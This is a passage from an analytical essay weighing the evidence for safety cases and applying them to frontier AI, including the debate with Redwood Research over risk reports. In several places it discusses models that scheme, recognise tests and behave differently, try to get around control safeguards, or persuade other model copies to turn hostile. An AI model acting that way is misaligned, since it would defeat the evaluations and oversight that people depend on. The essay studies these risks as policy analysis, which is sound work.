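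The 70% figure also came from the safety cases. Operators calculated the risks while seeking permission to operate, and some of the improvements were still only plans. The figure therefore shows how much safer the operators expected to become, and the actual improvement may differ.

HSE's record of what happened during its reviews is better evidence. By March 1995 it had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before it would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. After such challenges, the operator of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines. The owner of one drilling rig, who had not shown that the rig's risks were tolerable, withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. Nobody can say how many accidents these changes prevented, but they began with a review and relied on HSE's power to refuse a safety case.

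The evaluation also included surveys. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Lord Cullen's report. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. But more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for producing the safety cases, so some of that confidence was based on a misunderstanding.

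Later studies also relied heavily on opinion. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the "perceived" benefits and disadvantages of the offshore regime. Wilkinson quotes its finding of "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies found and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

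NASA published two studies of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases as well as arguments about security and other properties. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) described twelve examples from a range of fields. *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), by the same team, assessed seven claims about the method using case studies and expert interviews.

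*When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) summarises the 2017 study's verdicts. The team found good support for the claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they help with complex and innovative systems. It was less sure that they are an efficient route to certification. It also judged the claim that assurance cases "are successful where suitable" to be well founded, but this claim is hard to disprove, because a defender can blame any failure on an unsuitable setting. Habli and colleagues add that the study relied entirely on existing literature and interviewees' self-reports.

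British hospitals offer a closer precedent for AI, because they adopted safety cases from other industries. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) warned about "tick-box" safety cases and the lack of evidence that the method works. For *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati, Martin and Lamé (2023) studied 13 safety cases from a programme at nine hospitals and drew on 143 interviews. Writing a safety case sometimes uncovered unknown hazards. But senior leaders were less confident that the documents could assure them a service was safe, and staff found many hazards they had no power to fix. Liberati and colleagues called the approach promising but advised against a "drag and drop" transfer. AI developers may likewise find that a safety case helps them discover problems well before it can justify a release.

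Critics also need to say which practice they mean, since engineers do not always use the methods researchers recommend. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found a gap between the published methods for judging confidence and what practitioners need. If an AI developer does not use one of the newer methods, many companies in older industries may not use it either.

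### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. If disasters happen at random, the chance of having none in *t* years at a rate of *r* per year is:

P(no disasters) = e^(−*rt*)

At the old rate, the chance of going 60 years without a disaster is about 5%. Researchers using the usual 5% significance threshold would therefore need about 60 years without a disaster before they could conclude that the rate had fallen. Even at the new rate, there is about a 78% chance of at least one disaster in that time, in which case they would miss a very large improvement. The industry's technology would also have changed several times while they waited.

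Wilkinson explains that the rate of injuries that keep people off work does not correlate with the risk of a major accident, so a platform can reduce falls and sprains without making an explosion less likely.

Comparing two regimes is also difficult. HSE tried to compare its system for independently verifying offshore equipment with the certificates that system replaced. It had too little cost data and could not separate the effect of verification from other changes, so it interviewed people instead.

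Habli and colleagues suggest studying each step by which a safety case is supposed to help. For aircraft software, researchers could compare a safety case in GSN with a hazard log and with the documents that DO-178C requires. They would first ask whether each one helped engineers understand how software failures lead to hazards, and then count safety events over five years. A more rigorous argument might plausibly add little for a familiar braking system but prevent accidents when an unmanned aircraft has to taxi by itself. Frontier AI is more like the taxiing system. Nobody has run this study, which would be expensive.

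There is also little evidence that the alternatives to safety cases work. Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, say that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work". Rushby, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, says much the same of the aviation software standard DO-178C, and concludes that it is hard to predict how well the standard would work in a changed environment. The lack of evidence for safety cases is a reason to be modest about them, but AI developers have no proven alternative to choose instead.

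### Is AI a different kind of problem?

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. In 2024 he argued that safety engineering is a misleading model for AI, for two reasons. First, safety engineers mostly try to prevent accidents, whereas AI companies mostly write safety cases about adversaries, either malicious users or the AI itself. Second, an aircraft is hard to make safe because it has many parts, though engineers understand each one, whereas an AI system may have a fairly simple design built around one component that nobody understands.

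An adversary can invalidate basic calculations of failure probability. If two independent valves each fail once in 1,000 demands, both will fail together about once in a million. But a saboteur who has disabled the first valve can then disable the second, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Shlegeris knew that some engineers had adapted safety cases to security but considered this work experimental.

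He is right about the calculations, but a safety case is a way of setting out an argument, and that argument can assume an adversary. A control argument already does, since it is about whether the safeguards would hold if the model tried to get around them. Older industries face adversaries too. ONR assesses nuclear sites' security plans as well as their safety cases, although under separate regulations. Ordinary hazard analysis also works well for AI harms that involve no adversary, such as an agent deleting hospital records by mistake. In the discussion that followed, Shlegeris conceded that he had taken for granted that developers must analyse AI systems as adversaries.

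Other differences cause problems even when nobody is hostile. Kelly's definition ties safety to a particular context, and a general-purpose model has too many contexts to list. Engineers write safety cases for specific power stations rather than for nuclear fission in general. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* describes a related problem, "under-specificity", the gap between what people want from an AI system and the specification its developers work from. This gap makes it hard for engineers and regulators to set concrete requirements and test against them. A company that uses a model for a single job can narrow the context, as the fictional RobotCorp did. But RobotCorp's safety case would not cover a stranger who uses the same model to plan an attack, so the model's developer would still need its own safety case.

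Developers also replace their models quickly. DeepMind expected its scheming case to cover about four months of new models, whereas EDF spent more than two years gathering evidence and revising its safety case for one reactor. To keep up, an AI developer would have to reuse most of its argument each time. Safety engineers have two tools for this, argument patterns (reusable outlines) and modular safety cases (whose parts can change separately), but neither is a well-tested solution. Habli and colleagues found few reports of anyone reusing patterns, especially between organisations, and they call the wider adoption of modular cases an open question.

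A developer has to decide whether to release a new model before it has any operating history. Nuclear power was also new when British engineers began writing safety cases in the 1950s, so a lack of history is a poor reason to exempt AI. But a reactor runs for decades, and its engineers learn more about the same machine each year. An AI developer may be about to release its next model by the time it has learned much about how people use the current one.

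A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. The Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 is a partial precedent. Software in the company's diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and AI developers can likewise study how models behave in ordinary use. But people had written the code Volkswagen used to cheat, so investigators could find it, and nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way. A developer also can't safely release a model to discover whether it would cause a catastrophe.

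Safety engineers can answer that a system is safety-critical if its failure could cause harm, however unusual its design. By that definition, a model that helps to select military targets or writes software for industrial robots is safety-critical. Safety rules already cover the robots, so they can be applied to the software that controls them without an analogy. This argument is strong for such uses, but it does not show that the same model needs a safety case to help with homework.

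Engineers also see novelty as a reason for more rigour. A 2007 British defence standard includes the McDermid Square, a diagram named after John McDermid, which calls for more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny as the problem and the solution become less familiar. Winstead similarly advises that fixed rules are adequate for well-established technology with a simple design and limited consequences, while novel, complex and critical systems need an explicit argument. Frontier AI is novel, complex and critical, so it needs the more rigorous treatment under both approaches.

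The McDermid Square is a judgement about how much evidence to require, which Habli and colleagues present as a testable theory. It does not help developers find the extra evidence, and some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone will find it in time.

### Greenblatt's case for reporting risk

Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. The two main obstacles, in his view, were securing a model against theft by the most capable states and reducing the risk of scheming to a low level. He thought companies were unlikely to do both within about four years, and he doubted that a company that failed would slow down by itself.

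This affects which research is worth doing. If a team works for a year on a test to support a safety case, but the company would release the model even if it failed, the test cannot change the decision. Greenblatt would prefer researchers to look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, and companies to publish reports on the risks they find. He thinks better evidence would help more than another argument for safety, because people disagree so much about the size of the risk. He also worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly, an objection Leveson also makes.

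Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides of this argument. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, so a bad result can change a company's plans. But Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and it stayed on sale afterward.

Safety engineers could reply that Greenblatt is describing paper safety, which their field already condemns. MIT's account of risk management in the oil industry describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. They would say that a good safety case starts with hazards and changes the design. In principle, then, safety cases need not encourage bad thinking. But engineers have warned against paper safety for years, and companies in older industries have produced it anyway.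 AI developers are under more time pressure, so they could easily do the same.

A risk report does not remove the temptation either, because a company can understate a risk just as it can overstate safety. METR's reviews found several places where Anthropic's evidence was weaker than its conclusion. A risk report also needs the same kind of argument as a safety case. To say that a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, its developer has to identify how that could happen, estimate the likelihood of each route and explain why the list is complete. The main difference is that a risk report can reach an alarming conclusion and still count as a success.

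Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four categories, also prefers risk reports for now. He thinks they are less work and more acceptable to American politicians. But he still values safety cases for clarifying researchers' thinking, which can be useful even if no company ever completes one. Working on them led him to consider a fault too rare to appear in tests, in which one copy of a model turns hostile and then persuades the other copies to do the same. He thinks developers may need a mixture of models that do not share the same faults.

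### Withhold the model or release it with the risk stated?

The two sides agree on many of the facts. AISI said in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case, Bloomfield and Rushby think current testing gives very low confidence, and Greenblatt expects the problem to last for years. They differ more on how soon AI will become dangerous enough for these shortcomings to matter, and on whether a strict requirement would speed up the missing research. Evidence could eventually settle both questions.

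A developer that cannot yet make a safety case still has to decide whether to release its model. In the nuclear industry, an operator that cannot make its case does not start the reactor. Greenblatt mostly predicts what AI companies will do, and a prediction that they will go ahead does not show that they should. Anyone who thinks they should needs to show that withholding the model would be worse.

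In the debate over Shlegeris's argument, one participant thought developers could probably reduce the risk from a powerful but limited model to between 1% and 5%. The participant called this level of risk horrifying but thought accepting it might be worthwhile if, for example, a major war were imminent. Even 1% is 100,000 times the annual limit in the example by Buhl, Sett and colleagues.

The usual argument for accepting such a risk is that a less careful rival would otherwise release a model first. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 5% chance. If releasing the first model keeps the second off the market, the total risk falls from 5% to 2%. But if the rival releases its model anyway, and the two risks are independent, the total rises to about 7%. The argument depends on how the rival would respond. A developer that relies on it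 should provide evidence about the rival as well as about its own model, especially since it has a commercial reason to believe that releasing is the responsible choice. A regulator with authority over both companies could avoid the dilemma by blocking both releases.

Regulators in older industries have sometimes let operators continue before they met the standard. Britain's first offshore safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, but existing installations had until the end of November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. On seven of the 13 installations in HSE's study, the calculated risk of death before improvements was above one in 1,000 per year for someone continuously exposed.

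A similar arrangement might suit AI models that people already depend on. The developer would state the risk, commit to reducing it by a deadline, and withdraw the model if it missed that deadline. The argument for patience is weaker for a model that nobody uses yet, because holding it back doesn't disrupt any users. The offshore arrangement also relied on a fixed date after which operating without an accepted safety case was illegal, and developers of frontier models face no such date. Most of the people in danger offshore were workers on the installations, whereas a frontier model could harm people who have never used it.
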